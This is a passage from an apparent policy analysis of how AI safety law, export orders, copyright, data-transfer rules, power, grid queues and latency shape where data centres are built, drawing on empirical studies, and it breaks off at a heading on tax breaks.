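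The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the likeliest authority. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, usually about particular buyers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. American export rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so an export order could apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways of getting round the models' safeguards. The company considered these workarounds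 minor and common to other developers' models.

This was a single directive, unlike the published duties in the EU or California, but it is the clearest recent case of a state affecting computing abroad through the company that controls it. Servers in Norway that ran Fable 5 would have lost it along with servers in Ohio. The order bound the company, so Anthropic could not have kept the model available by moving the work to a foreign data centre.

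Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, called Washington's "off switch" an investment risk for Canadian provinces that are betting on data centres. Any site that relies on one American developer faces that risk. But Anthropic turned the models off for all its customers, so American sites lost the same work, and the order gave nobody a reason to build in Ohio instead of Alberta. The next order could affect fewer customers in practice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, and a developer with such controls could cut off only foreigners. Canadians would then lose the model even if the server was in Ohio. A province that wanted protection from the off switch would need a developer outside American control,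 because having the data centre in Canada would not be enough.

### Copyright and the place of training

Copyright is different because each country's law governs the copies made on its territory. Training a model normally involves copying the works in its training data, so the location of the computers can decide which country's law applies.

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, which the High Court in London decided in November 2025, shows how much the location of training can matter. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, of training on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. During the trial Getty dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it had taken place in Britain. The computers were in American data centres. Getty also argued that supplying the finished model in Britain was unlawful,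 but the judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model did not store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point on trade marks, over generated images that bore its watermark, and later obtained permission to appeal on the copyright question.

Stability had its head office and customers in Britain, but the British claim over training failed because the computers were elsewhere. Any developer whose training data includes disputed works therefore has a reason to train outside Britain. Developers still face copyright claims in the United States, where Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Japan and Singapore have broad legal exceptions for copying to analyse data, so on copyright alone a developer might prefer them to Britain or the United States.

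The EU has tried to stop AI providers from gaining an edge in Europe by training under laxer copyright rules elsewhere. According to recital 106 of the AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market should have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind its training took place.

Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create duties. The binding text, in Article 53, requires developers to have a policy of respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from AI training, and the Commission can fine those without one. The EU has therefore made this regulatory duty follow the customer, but a copyright owner's own claim still depends on where the copying took place. A German photographer whose pictures a developer copied in Texas gains no new right to sue under German copyright law.

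This gives companies a reason to choose carefully where they train, but much less reason to move the servers that run finished models. In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable over German song lyrics that its models had memorised and could reproduce for users. A developer that moved its servers to Norway would still be delivering the lyrics to people in Germany.

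## The case that the kind of rule decides: what data-transfer laws did

Copyright law can push training out of a country because it applies where the copying happens. Data-transfer laws, which limit sending personal data to other countries, have the opposite effect, because a company that can't send its customers' records abroad has to process them at home. Whether a rule repels data centres may therefore depend on whether it makes computing in the country compulsory, makes it more expensive, or does neither.

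Apple's first Chinese data centre is an example of the pull. Fortune (2017) reported that Apple was opening it to comply with a new law that required foreign companies to store Chinese users' data in China. The rules also required a Chinese company to run the service, so Apple took on a local partner. The law may not have been the only reason, since Apple said the data centre would also make its services faster and more reliable, according to IBTimes UK.

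Few laws go as far as China's. *Cloud Strategy & Data Localization* (Akkaya and Ülgen, 2026) uses the term data localisation for a legal duty to store and process certain data within the country. India has such a duty for payment data. The GDPR lets companies send personal data to any country whose protection the European Commission has approved, and to other countries if they use safeguards such as contracts that bind the recipient. But the exporter stays liable for how the recipient treats the data, and an approval may not last. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the approval that covered American companies, and the Commission did not approve a replacement until July 2023. A company might keep its data in Europe to avoid that risk. Brazil's privacy law also permits storage abroad in most cases, but having data centres in the country makes it easier to comply, according to *Data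 Centers* (2026).

### Counting openings before and after a law

The most thorough study of whether these laws bring data centres is Kässi and Lehdonvirta's *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (2026). They counted data centre openings in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024 and checked whether the number changed after a country adopted a strict law.

The researchers rated each country's rules on a scale from 0, for no rules on transfers, to 6, for a requirement that the government approve every transfer. The EU is at 4, Russia at 5 and China at 6. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model read the full text of each law and assigned a level. A human reviewer independently classified 20 of the laws and agreed with the model on all of them. The researchers counted a law as strict if it was at level 4 or above, meaning at least as strict as the GDPR. By the end of 2024, 71 countries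 had a strict law.

Those 71 countries are richer on average and have better internet connections than the rest, so they would probably have gained more data centres even without the laws. To account for this, Kässi and Lehdonvirta used an event study, which compares each country with its own past and then subtracts the change over the same years in countries without a strict law. If a country went from four openings a year to seven after passing its law, while countries without one went from two to four, the estimated effect of the law would be one extra opening a year.

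The method assumes that both groups would have gained the same number of openings if no country had passed a law. Nobody can check this directly, but openings in the two groups moved closely together in the years before adoption, which makes it more plausible. A government could still have passed its privacy law alongside other policies that attracted data centres, and the event study alone can't separate their effects.

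### What happened to openings

Across all 158 countries, the study found no clear effect. A strict law was followed by 0.68 more openings a year, compared with an earlier average of about 3.2 in the countries that adopted one. The standard error was 0.97, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 openings a year to a gain of about 2.6. The average is hard to estimate precisely because openings are very unevenly spread. Countries had no openings in 68% of the yearly observations, but one country had 189 in a single year.

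The pattern is clearer in countries whose industries are close to final consumers, as retail is and mining is not. Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume that these economies handle more personal data, so a data-transfer law should matter more to them. In these countries, a strict law was followed by 1.3 more openings a year, an increase of about a third. In the others, the increase was close to zero. Richer countries gained about one opening a year, though the evidence for that is weaker, and poorer countries gained none. In the groups where openings rose, stricter laws were followed by larger increases, as one would expect if the laws were the cause.

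The researchers compared six groups, and testing more groups makes it more likely that one will show an effect by luck. After they corrected for this, the evidence for an effect in consumer-facing economies became much weaker. The p-value rose from 0.05 to 0.18, which means that if the laws had no effect anywhere, luck would produce a result at least that strong in at least one of the six groups about 18% of the time. When the researchers capped each country's most extreme years, the corrected p-value fell to 0.001. They regard those years as noise, which is reasonable. But a country may also gain many of its data centres in a few exceptional years, so the capped result should not settle the matter by itself.

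The 71 laws also provide fewer than 71 independent tests, because all the EU countries share the GDPR. Some of the results have changed between versions of the paper. In a draft from January 2026, Kässi and Lehdonvirta counted 63 adopting countries and reported statistically significant increases in larger economies as well as consumer-facing ones. In the April version, after they reclassified some laws, only the consumer-facing result was statistically significant before the correction.

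Sites vary in size, so the researchers repeated the analysis using megawatts. Across all countries, the estimated gain was 21.5 megawatts a year with a standard error of 32, so there was again no clear effect. In consumer-facing economies, the estimated gain was 78.7 megawatts a year, compared with an earlier average of 17.3.

The capacity estimate is suspiciously large, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. It implies that a third more sites brought more than five times as much capacity. Dividing the capacity estimate by the estimate for sites gives about 59 megawatts for each additional site, compared with an average of about 4 for the earlier ones. Part of the explanation is that the database records each site's latest capacity, not its capacity on opening, so any later expansion counts as if it had been there from the start. The capacity estimate makes it less likely that the extra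 sites were all tiny, but it is a poor guide to how much capacity a law brings.

### Was it the law?

To see whether other policies might explain the increase, Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked at data centres that mine cryptocurrency. Miners handle no personal data, so a data-transfer law should not affect them, but they might benefit if a government were trying to attract data centres in general. Openings of mining sites did not change after the laws. This makes a general investment drive a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because miners look for cheap electricity, and a government that wanted to attract cloud operators might have offered miners nothing.

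The researchers also checked whether the additional data centres displaced openings in nearby countries. For each country that adopted a law, they counted openings in the rest of its region and found no change. However, this test would miss moves between continents, such as from Virginia to Frankfurt. The GDPR should cause moves of this kind, because it lets data flow freely within the EU but restricts transfers out of it. Kässi and Lehdonvirta think such moves are unlikely because of latency, but plenty of data processing, such as overnight analysis of sales records, can tolerate a delay.

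Some evidence suggests that the largest companies comply without building anything. *Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised, applies a similar method to the major cloud operators' announcements of new data centre zones. It reports no increase in announcements after countries adopted strict transfer laws, even in the largest economies. The thesis suggests that operators satisfy the laws through legal and organisational changes, and that energy and existing networks matter more to where they build. This is hard to reconcile with the megawatt result, because cloud operators build many of the largest sites. Colocation companies may have built the extra capacity instead, but the data don't show who built it. Announcements of new zones are also rare, so the thesis could have missed a modest effect.

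Much of the data may already have been in countries where the laws allowed it to be. For *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025), Gamero-Garrido, Singh and colleagues loaded popular websites through household internet connections in 19 EU countries in 2022 and traced the servers that replied. On average, 2.3% of the servers were in countries that the EU had not approved. The researchers suggest that companies tend to keep servers close to users and so comply by default. In *Exploring Digital Sovereignty Through Data Flows* (2026), Leka studied 341 websites popular in France and found that companies stored data close to visitors and in countries with strong privacy laws. Countries near France usually have strong privacy laws, so it is difficult to tell how much those laws affect where companies store data.

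Türkiye is a small counterexample. It made data transfers abroad easier in 2024. According to Akkaya and Ülgen, Google Cloud announced plans in late 2025 for a group of data centres there with the telecoms company Turkcell, and Amazon later announced plans of its own. These are only announcements, and Türkiye's large market may explain them, but the looser rules evidently did not deter the companies.

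### How a law can reduce computing and still attract data centres

Strict privacy law also reduces how much computing companies do. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare European companies with American ones of similar size in the same industries. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than expected from the comparison. Their use may have grown more slowly than in America, so the gap does not show that they deleted data. The results were similar for companies that used no other cloud provider, so switching providers is unlikely to explain the gap.

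The researchers estimate that the GDPR made data 22% more expensive for companies. Companies could not easily replace data with more computing, because they mostly need the two together, so they cut back on both. Total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most companies spend.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta built a model to explain how a law could reduce computing and still bring data centres. In the model, a company can compute at home or abroad, and computing is cheaper abroad. The law forces it to do at least a certain share at home, and a stricter law raises that share. Computing then becomes more expensive on average, so the company does less of it, but has to do a larger share of it at home.

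An example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a unit of computing costs 1 abroad and 1.2 at home, and the law requires 20% of computing to be done at home. The average price is then 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.04. If a stricter law raises the required share to 40%, the average price rises to 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.08.

How much the company cuts back depends on how quickly extra computing loses its value. Suppose output grows with the square root of computing (an exponent of 0.5), so that four times the computing gives twice the output. The company buys computing until the last unit earns only what it costs, which makes the amount it buys proportional to 1 divided by the price squared. The stricter law therefore multiplies total computing by (1.04 ÷ 1.08)², or about 0.927, so a total of 100 units falls to about 93. Computing at home rises from 20 units to about 37, an increase of 85%, while computing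 abroad falls from 80 units to about 56.

With the same exponent and a required share of 40%, a slightly stricter law would reduce computing at home only if computing there cost more than 3.5 times as much as computing abroad. The gain is larger in bigger markets and in economies that use more data, which matches the pattern in the openings.

That match is weaker support than it may seem, because Kässi and Lehdonvirta designed the model after seeing the results it was meant to explain. A better test is its prediction that strict laws bring more data centres where computing at home is cheaper. They found larger increases in countries that generate more electricity, which they use as a stand-in for cheaper power. But those countries also tend to be richer, so wealth may explain the result instead.

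The model does not fully reconcile the two studies either. Demirer and colleagues left out multinationals and studied European companies that already used only European data centres. These companies had no computing abroad to bring home, at least with the provider studied, so their 15% cut reduced demand for data centres in Europe. To explain the new data centres, other companies, probably multinationals, would have to have moved more work into Europe than these companies cut. That is plausible, but neither study measured it.

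Companies would already do their computing at home if it were cheaper there, so a law that brings data centres into a country this way makes them pay more. Some may leave the market instead, and Akkaya and Ülgen say that Russia's strict localisation rules added to the pressure on companies to leave. China eased some of its transfer rules in 2024 to reduce friction for business. The OECD's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* estimates that banning transfers in every sector would have nearly nine times the economic impact of bans in selected sectors.

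### What carries over to AI safety law

AI safety laws don't require companies to compute in any particular country, so they contain nothing that would produce the increase that followed some data-transfer laws. Kässi and Lehdonvirta's findings therefore don't support the claim that regulating AI will attract data centres.

Their model can still show what an AI safety rule might do. In a footnote they consider a law that also adds legal and audit costs to each unit of computing. Suppose these costs raise the average price of computing by 1%, wherever the computer is, and the share of computing that must be done at home stays at 20%.

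| | Total computing | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% required at home | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 40% required at home | 93 | 37 | 56 |
| 20% required at home, plus a 1% compliance cost | 98 | 19.6 | 78.4 |

With the compliance cost, the company does 2% less computing both at home and abroad. The country loses a little computing, but none of it moves to another country.

Even this may overstate the loss, because the GDPR makes each additional customer record more expensive to hold, while most AI safety duties apply once per model or once per company. Writing a safety framework costs about the same whether the model runs on a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. Such a fixed cost does not change how much computing is worth buying. It could keep a small developer out of a market altogether, but the economic model leaves out this effect because it holds the number of companies fixed.

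A rule that applies only to computers inside the country would tend to push computing abroad. Suppose there is no data-transfer law, and a unit of computing costs 1 at home and 1.05 abroad, so companies do all of it at home. If a new rule adds 0.1 to every unit run on a domestic machine, the price at home rises to 1.1 and the computing moves abroad. If the rule instead adds 0.1 to every unit that serves domestic customers, wherever the machine is, the prices become 1.1 and 1.15, and the computing stays. In reality companies face different prices, so only some would move under the first rule, but the second would still give them no reason to move. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models are like the second rule. A licence for training runs in a country's data centres would be like the first, and a moratorium on new data centres would prevent companies from building there at any price.

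Leka cites a 2016 study by Rochelandet and Tai that similarly found countries with stricter rules on collecting data were less attractive places for internet companies to set up. One privacy law can discourage companies, because its rules on collecting data make business more expensive, and also keep their computing in place, because its rules on transferring data make leaving harder.

The evidence from privacy law can only partly answer a question about AI. The data end in 2024 and cover data centres of every kind, few of them built to train the largest models. Kässi and Lehdonvirta warn that advanced training needs specialised chips, which are concentrated in certain places and subject to export controls. A data-transfer law could bring a country more data centres for ordinary business and leave it just as dependent on foreign computers for training.

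Inference is different, because running a model for users often means processing their personal data. A hospital in Lyon that uses an AI system to summarise patient records has to follow the GDPR, which gives it a reason to prefer a system that runs in Europe. A developer that moved its inference out of Europe because of the AI Act would still have its duties under that act, and would also have to deal with the GDPR's restrictions on transferring personal data abroad.

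The EU's plans for more data centres depend on a law separate from the AI Act, the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June as part of an effort to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The act would also give public bodies criteria for judging whether a cloud service has enough protection from foreign control, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). If those criteria led public buyers to prefer European services, the act could attract data centres in much the same way as a data-transfer law, whether or not the AI Act became stricter or looser.

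## How much power, grid access, land, water and latency weigh

Data-transfer laws differ between countries, but a company also has to choose among regions and counties that share the same national laws. Researchers have studied that choice most closely in the United States, where they can match the addresses of thousands of data centres to local records on power plants, internet speeds, jobs and taxes. Their results roughly indicate how much each factor matters, and how much an AI law could matter too.

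### Colocation and cloud sites before the AI boom

*Where the Cloud Rests* (Pan Fang and Greenstein, 2025) studies where American data centres opened in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic changed where people worked and used the internet. Pan Fang and Greenstein used county data on population density, industries and operating costs to predict where colocation companies would build, and compared the results with the sites the major cloud operators chose.

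Colocation companies stayed close to their customers. Every metropolitan area with more than 700,000 residents had at least one colocation data centre, while many mid-sized cities had none, according to *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?*, a summary from Rice Business, at Pan Fang's university. Land and operations cost more in a city, but hospitals and trading firms will pay for a short connection, and a site needs many such customers to cover its fixed costs. The World Bank book *Place, Productivity, and Prosperity*, citing a 2020 version of the research, reports that a data centre was 2.7% more likely to open in a county with one standard deviation more information workers (a typical gap between counties). It was 4.2% more likely for the same gap in finance, insurance and property workers.

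Cloud operators built huge sites in a few thinly populated places with cheap electricity and plenty of land. For them, Pan Fang said, "location is a question of cost before geography". They also clustered their sites around major network routes, and Ashburn in Northern Virginia became a hub partly because early internet networks met there. Construction costs, network connections and reliable power seem to have influenced them more than tax incentives did.

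A colocation company that serves banks in Los Angeles attracts them mainly by being nearby. It would lose that advantage by moving to Nevada, so it would be unlikely to leave California over an AI law. Cloud operators are freer to move, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so their sites are the ones an AI safety law could most plausibly affect.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. In *The Uneven Geography of Digital Infrastructure*, Papadakis and Savona (2024) found that data centres per head were highest in a few small countries that export financial services and are known as tax havens. Banks' need for nearby computers could explain this, and so could low taxes.

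AI has since moved more of the industry towards the cloud operators' approach. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used language models to analyse statements about site choice in company reports, policy documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025. They found that older data centres were spread out to be near users, while new AI sites cluster where there is plenty of energy, a mature grid and good fibre. This method picks up the reasons people give in public, which may not be the ones that determined the choice. For example, a company that chose a site for its tax break might prefer to cite the local wind power.

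### Power plants, fast internet and closed coal plants

*Urban infrastructure and fossil fuel industrial legacy drive US data center siting*, by Ancona, Lauber Bonomo, Rozhkov and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed study of recent sites. They bought a list of 4,283 American data centres and found 97.5% of them in metropolitan or micropolitan areas, which are groups of counties around a city or large town. This is compatible with Pan Fang and Greenstein's findings, because such areas include a lot of open land on their outskirts.

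The researchers then tested which local conditions are associated with having more data centres, first across 910 cities and then across 2,137 counties. The table shows their results as multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means that a place one standard deviation above average on that factor is expected to have twice as many data centres as an otherwise identical place that is average on it.

| Factor | Cities | Counties |
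|---|---|---|
| Capacity of local power plants | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| IT jobs | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Broadband quality | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Retired coal plants | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| State tax incentives | 1.1 | No clear effect |
| Natural hazards | 0.6 | No clear effect |
| Strain on the power grid | No clear effect | 0.6 |
| Variability of electricity prices | No clear effect | 0.9 |
| Water shortage | No clear effect | No clear effect |
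| Land price | Not tested | No clear effect |

Ancona and colleagues conclude that power plant capacity matters most, but their evidence is weaker than they suggest. In the county test, broadband has a larger multiplier than power plant capacity. The researchers also adjusted IT jobs, but not power plant capacity, for population, so part of the apparent effect of capacity may be that big cities have more power plants and more data centres. The Washington area has 610 data centres, more than twice as many as any other, yet it isn't among the ten cities where power plant capacity contributes most to the model's estimate. The multipliers also cannot hold in extreme cases, because Houston has so much generating capacity that the model would multiply its expected number of data centres by more than a million.

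The test also counts sites instead of megawatts. In Louisiana the average data centre has a capacity of 306 megawatts and the median about 4, so a few very large sites account for most of the capacity. The findings therefore describe ordinary city data centres better than the AI sites that governments are competing for.

Power plants may also follow data centres. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, tracked counties from 2010 to 2024. Where data centre floor area was about 2.7 times larger, companies added 2 to 3 megawatts more generating capacity. The estimate rose sharply three years after a county's first data centre, about as long as it takes to build and connect a large power plant, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Ma takes the overall pattern as evidence that data centres don't mainly go where power is already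 plentiful, but concedes that data centre companies might pick a county because they expect new capacity there. The study also measures only new capacity, which a county with plenty to spare would not need.

Closed coal plants are better evidence that developers look for existing grid connections. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* explains that data centres can use the power lines a closed plant leaves behind. Areas with a federal designation for coal closures contain 6.5% of the data centres under development, but only 3.0% of those in operation. The designation also steers clean-energy investment to these areas, which may explain some of the difference. Maurizio Porfiri, who led the research, adds in *The Data Center Treasure Hunt* that owners may reopen some retired plants. States that get more of their electricity from coal do not have noticeably more data centres, so developers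 seem to want the grid connection rather than coal power. Of the projects under development, 69% are outside every area the federal policy covers.

### The same five gigawatts in six places

A region can have plenty of power plants but still be unable to deliver electricity to a particular site. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, showed how much sites can differ by adding identical data centres at six locations in a computer model of the Texas grid. They simulated May to October using weather from five different years, at first without adding any power lines or plants.

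Data centres drawing a constant 5 gigawatts would use about 22 terawatt-hours (TWh) over those six months. At Houston, Austin, Tolar and the south of Dallas–Fort Worth, the grid fell short by between 0.025 and 0.14 TWh, less than 1% of that demand. It fell short by 5.6 TWh, or about a quarter, at Abilene and by 18.7 TWh, or about 85%, at Childress, a small town in the north of the state. Even with a tenth of the load, the shortfall at Childress was 0.5 TWh.

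Extra power plants and batteries elsewhere on the grid fixed these shortfalls at five of the six locations, but not at Childress, because the lines into the area could not carry enough power. Building new lines as well fixed them at all six. So did putting gas plants next to the data centres, which at Childress cost slightly less than the new lines. A weak grid therefore doesn't rule out a place if someone is prepared to build the missing infrastructure. OpenAI's best-known data centre is in Abilene, one of the two worst locations in the model.

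Texas would be an obvious destination for a company escaping Californian rules, but its grid has limits too. Zhou and colleagues counted 371 announced data centre projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. With no new infrastructure, the shortfall would equal 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity that the grid did supply. Many announced projects never get built, so the actual shortfall should be smaller, but companies arriving from California would compete for power with those that do.

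### Years in the queue

Companies can build data centres faster than utilities can expand the grid. According to *Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a very large data centre takes one to two years to build, while a new transmission line takes four to eight years to permit and build. The wait for large transformers and power cables roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), and some companies have finished buildings that they cannot connect to the grid.

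The longest waits are in Europe. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (2026) cites European research in which congestion at established hubs delays new connections by up to 13 years, and Qu and colleagues mention reports of waits of more than a decade in Britain. Better siting and more flexible agreements, under which developers take power in phases or accept less when the grid is strained, could cut the wait to about a year. *From Grid to Chip* describes an estimate that the existing US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of its present peak, if large users could cut back slightly.

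Governments and grid operators could save a developer several years by changing their connection rules. No AI safety law now in force makes a developer wait for permission to build a data centre, so weakening one would not save any of that time.

It is easier to show that grid queues delay projects than that they send projects abroad. At Loughton, for example, Nscale responded to the grid problem by looking for another source of power.

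Qu and colleagues modelled what would happen if companies moved planned data centres to better locations. They estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions, based on energy, water, fibre and land. Computing work in the model could travel over fibre to wherever it would run most cheaply within latency limits. If companies kept building near existing hubs, 10% to 15% of the world's data centres would still be waiting for a grid connection in 2030. If companies moved them to the best locations, more than 95% of the delayed capacity could open, and construction would cost 44% to 47% less. The preferred locations were Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

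The model picks sites for the whole world at once, which no company does, and with savings that large, it is unclear why companies haven't moved already. In the Arabian Peninsula, American export rules on chips may be one reason. Denmark, Finland and Sweden are in the EU, so the search for power leads partly to countries where the AI Act applies. But the model leaves out the act, so this doesn't show that companies would ignore it when choosing a site. A law could affect the results only by making investors see a country as riskier, since the model uses higher financing costs for such countries.

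### Cheap electricity and available electricity

Cloud operators prefer cheap electricity, but its effect on their choices is hard to measure because data centres also change its price. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) found in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that American states where prices stayed relatively low gained more data centre capacity than states where they rose sharply. Companies may have chosen those states for their prices, but new data centres can also lower the average price by sharing the fixed cost of power lines and plants.

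To separate the two, the researchers used the length of highway that the government had planned in each state in 1947. They argue that, after accounting for population and economic output, these plans are linked to today's power prices only through their effect on where data centres were built. They estimated that each 10% increase in data centre capacity lowered average household prices by about 0.4%. Planned highways are only a weak predictor of data centres, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the researchers warn that it could reverse if supply becomes tight. Still, the estimate suggests that data centres are partly a cause of low prices, in which case a simple comparison of states would exaggerate how much low prices attract them.

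California had the largest rise in household electricity prices in the study, and its data centre capacity grew slowly relative to its electricity demand. The data end in 2024, before Newsom signed SB 53. California was already behind other states before this AI law existed, though people could easily blame the law if the state falls further behind.

Low prices are an unreliable guide to whether a site can get power. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026) describes a test on an invented grid that resembles the one in Texas. The researchers placed a 1-gigawatt data centre at each of the 20 connection points with the lowest average prices, then checked whether the grid could still cope if any single component failed. A low price did not reliably mean that the grid had room, because the cheapest points were concentrated in areas that depended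 on the same limited lines. A developer that chose its shortlist by price alone could end up with several sites in the same congested area.

### Land and water

In the county test by Ancona and colleagues, land prices show no clear link to the number of data centres. The test was weak, though, because the prices came from a model based on 2010 data and many data centres occupy leased or converted buildings. The amount of land available probably matters more than its price, especially for the largest sites. Cloud operators were already looking for plenty of land in 2018 and 2019, and developers that generate their own electricity need even more. In the model by Qu and colleagues, the land around a site limits how much solar and wind power it can install.

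Water shortage had almost no effect on the number of data centres in either test. Phoenix, a desert city, is the fifth-largest hub in the country, with 154 data centres. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), companies choose sites mostly for power, fibre and land cost, and treat water as secondary if they consider it at all. One reason is that local residents bear much of the cost. In Newton County, Georgia, water bills have risen sharply since data centre construction began, and forecasters expect rates to rise by 33% over two years.

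Water can still stop an individual project, as permit limits did in Fort Meade, Florida. Studies of existing data centres miss these cases because they leave out cancelled projects. They would also miss any site that a company dropped because of an AI law.

### How far away a model can run

Latency matters less for training than for inference because no users are waiting for a response, although training chips have to be close to one another to exchange results quickly. Researchers disagree about how much latency matters for inference.

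A chatbot user waits between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds for the first word of an answer. Distance adds to that wait but hardly affects the speed of the words that follow, because the server sends them in a continuous stream. According to *AI Greenferencing* (2025), a network round trip of 20 milliseconds, enough to reach a wind farm many hundreds of kilometres away, lengthens the wait by only 1% to 8%. Queues inside the data centre can matter more than distance. *WANSpec* (2026) measured delays in different regions of Amazon's cloud and found that a request could sometimes get a faster answer from another continent because the nearer region was busy.

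*Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) puts typical round trips at 50 to 150 milliseconds and cites a 2022 estimate that the network often accounts for 20% to 40% of the total delay. Estimates of this share can differ and still be right, because it depends on how long the model takes to respond. A 100-millisecond round trip is a third of a 300-millisecond reply but only 5% of a two-second one. As chips and models get faster, distance will account for a larger share of the wait.

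Some tasks also need several trips between a server near the user and the data centre. Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, calculate the total delay as the sum of the time from the user to the nearby server, the time between that server and the data centre multiplied by the number of trips, the time spent in a queue, and the time the model takes to run. Suppose the nearby server is 20 milliseconds from the user, the queue takes 100 and the model takes 1,000. For a simple question that needs one trip, a data centre 10 milliseconds from the server would answer in 1,130 milliseconds and one 150 milliseconds away in 1,270, a difference few users would notice. If the task needs ten trips, for example because the system keeps searching a database near the user, the totals become 1,220 and 2,620 milliseconds, so the distant data centre takes more than twice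 as long.

When a conversation moves from one data centre to another, the new centre may have to reprocess everything said so far, which takes time and electricity, and the company pays to transfer the data. Overnight jobs with no ongoing conversation are therefore much easier to move abroad than an assistant that a doctor uses all day.

Luo and Yang's model treats law as a yes-or-no condition, excluding any data centre where the task would be illegal, however cheap it is. A data-transfer law can rule out a location this way, but the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models cannot, because they depend on where the customer is. If latency limits where inference can run less than people often assume, more of it could leave a country that regulated the machines themselves, for example by requiring a licence for domestic servers.

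### AI law in the lists of siting factors

Ma summarises the criteria that developers use, drawing mostly on guides and studies from 2024 to 2026. Power and grid capacity matter most, and fibre and closeness to internet exchange points matter nearly as much. Cool climates and a low risk of natural disasters come next. Water has become more important, but access to power often outweighs it. Developers also consider tax incentives, fast permits, land, political stability and renewable energy.

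AI regulation isn't on the list. Earthquakes are, so the omission is probably not because the list is short. The nearest item is political stability, which covers much larger risks than a duty to publish a safety framework. *Optimal County-Level Siting of Data Centers* (2026) names a narrower set of influences from earlier research, namely utility prices, network infrastructure and closeness to population centres. However, these lists are about buildings, and a company's lawyers or board would probably raise worries about AI law, rather than its site-selection team.

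Chen and colleagues come closest to identifying regulation as a factor. They report that Microsoft and Oracle expand mainly along "regulatory and tax-incentive corridors", while Google and Meta look for renewable energy and good connections and Amazon follows its markets. This suggests that some companies pay more attention to policy than others. But the category combines regulation with tax breaks, and it could include permits, energy rules and privacy law as well as AI law. The study did not test whether AI regulation drives siting, so the phrase does not show that it does.

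### What the siting studies could not have found

These studies could have missed an effect of AI safety rules because none of them included a measure of AI law. For most of the period they cover, there was hardly any such law to measure. Pan Fang and Greenstein's data come from 2018 and 2019, before any of the AI safety laws existed. Ma and Watten and colleagues use data that end in 2024, before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Ancona and colleagues took a single snapshot of American data centres in 2025, but companies had chosen most of those sites years earlier.

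Adding a variable for AI safety rules now would not help much. In the United States it would mostly separate California, New York and Illinois from the other states, so its estimated effect would include every other difference between the two groups, such as California's electricity prices. Kässi and Lehdonvirta could compare 71 countries that adopted strict data-transfer laws at different times, and their results were still imprecise.

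The results for state tax incentives show how hard it is to measure the effect of any state policy. Incentives had a small positive effect in the city test, but none in the county test or when the city test included only cities that already had a data centre. The city test could not reliably detect an effect much smaller than about 10%, and the true threshold may be higher because all the cities in a state share the same policy. An AI law that drove away one data centre in twenty would not show up in data like these.

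AI law could still influence where data centres get built, even though power dominates in these studies. A developer with only one site that can get electricity by 2028 will probably build there and accept the state's AI law, but a developer with three equally good sites might let a minor legal difference decide. The studies estimate averages across these situations, so they cannot show how often a company has such a choice.

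Applications for grid connections could be better evidence than counts of finished buildings. Companies file them years before a site opens, so a fall in Californian applications after SB 53 would show up long before a fall in openings. Developers often file several applications for one project, which makes the totals unreliable, but the duplicates could show where else a company considered building. If it applied in California, Nevada and Texas for the same data centre, its later withdrawals would show which places it had rejected.

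## What tax breaks, power prices and AI compliance are worth in money

A company choosing between several sites with enough power will compare their costs. AI safety rules cost developers something, so it helps to know how large a cost difference makes companies build elsewhere. Tax breaks provide the best evidence, because American states have given up billions of dollars to attract data centres and some have asked economists to check whether the tax breaks worked.

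### How much building do tax breaks cause?

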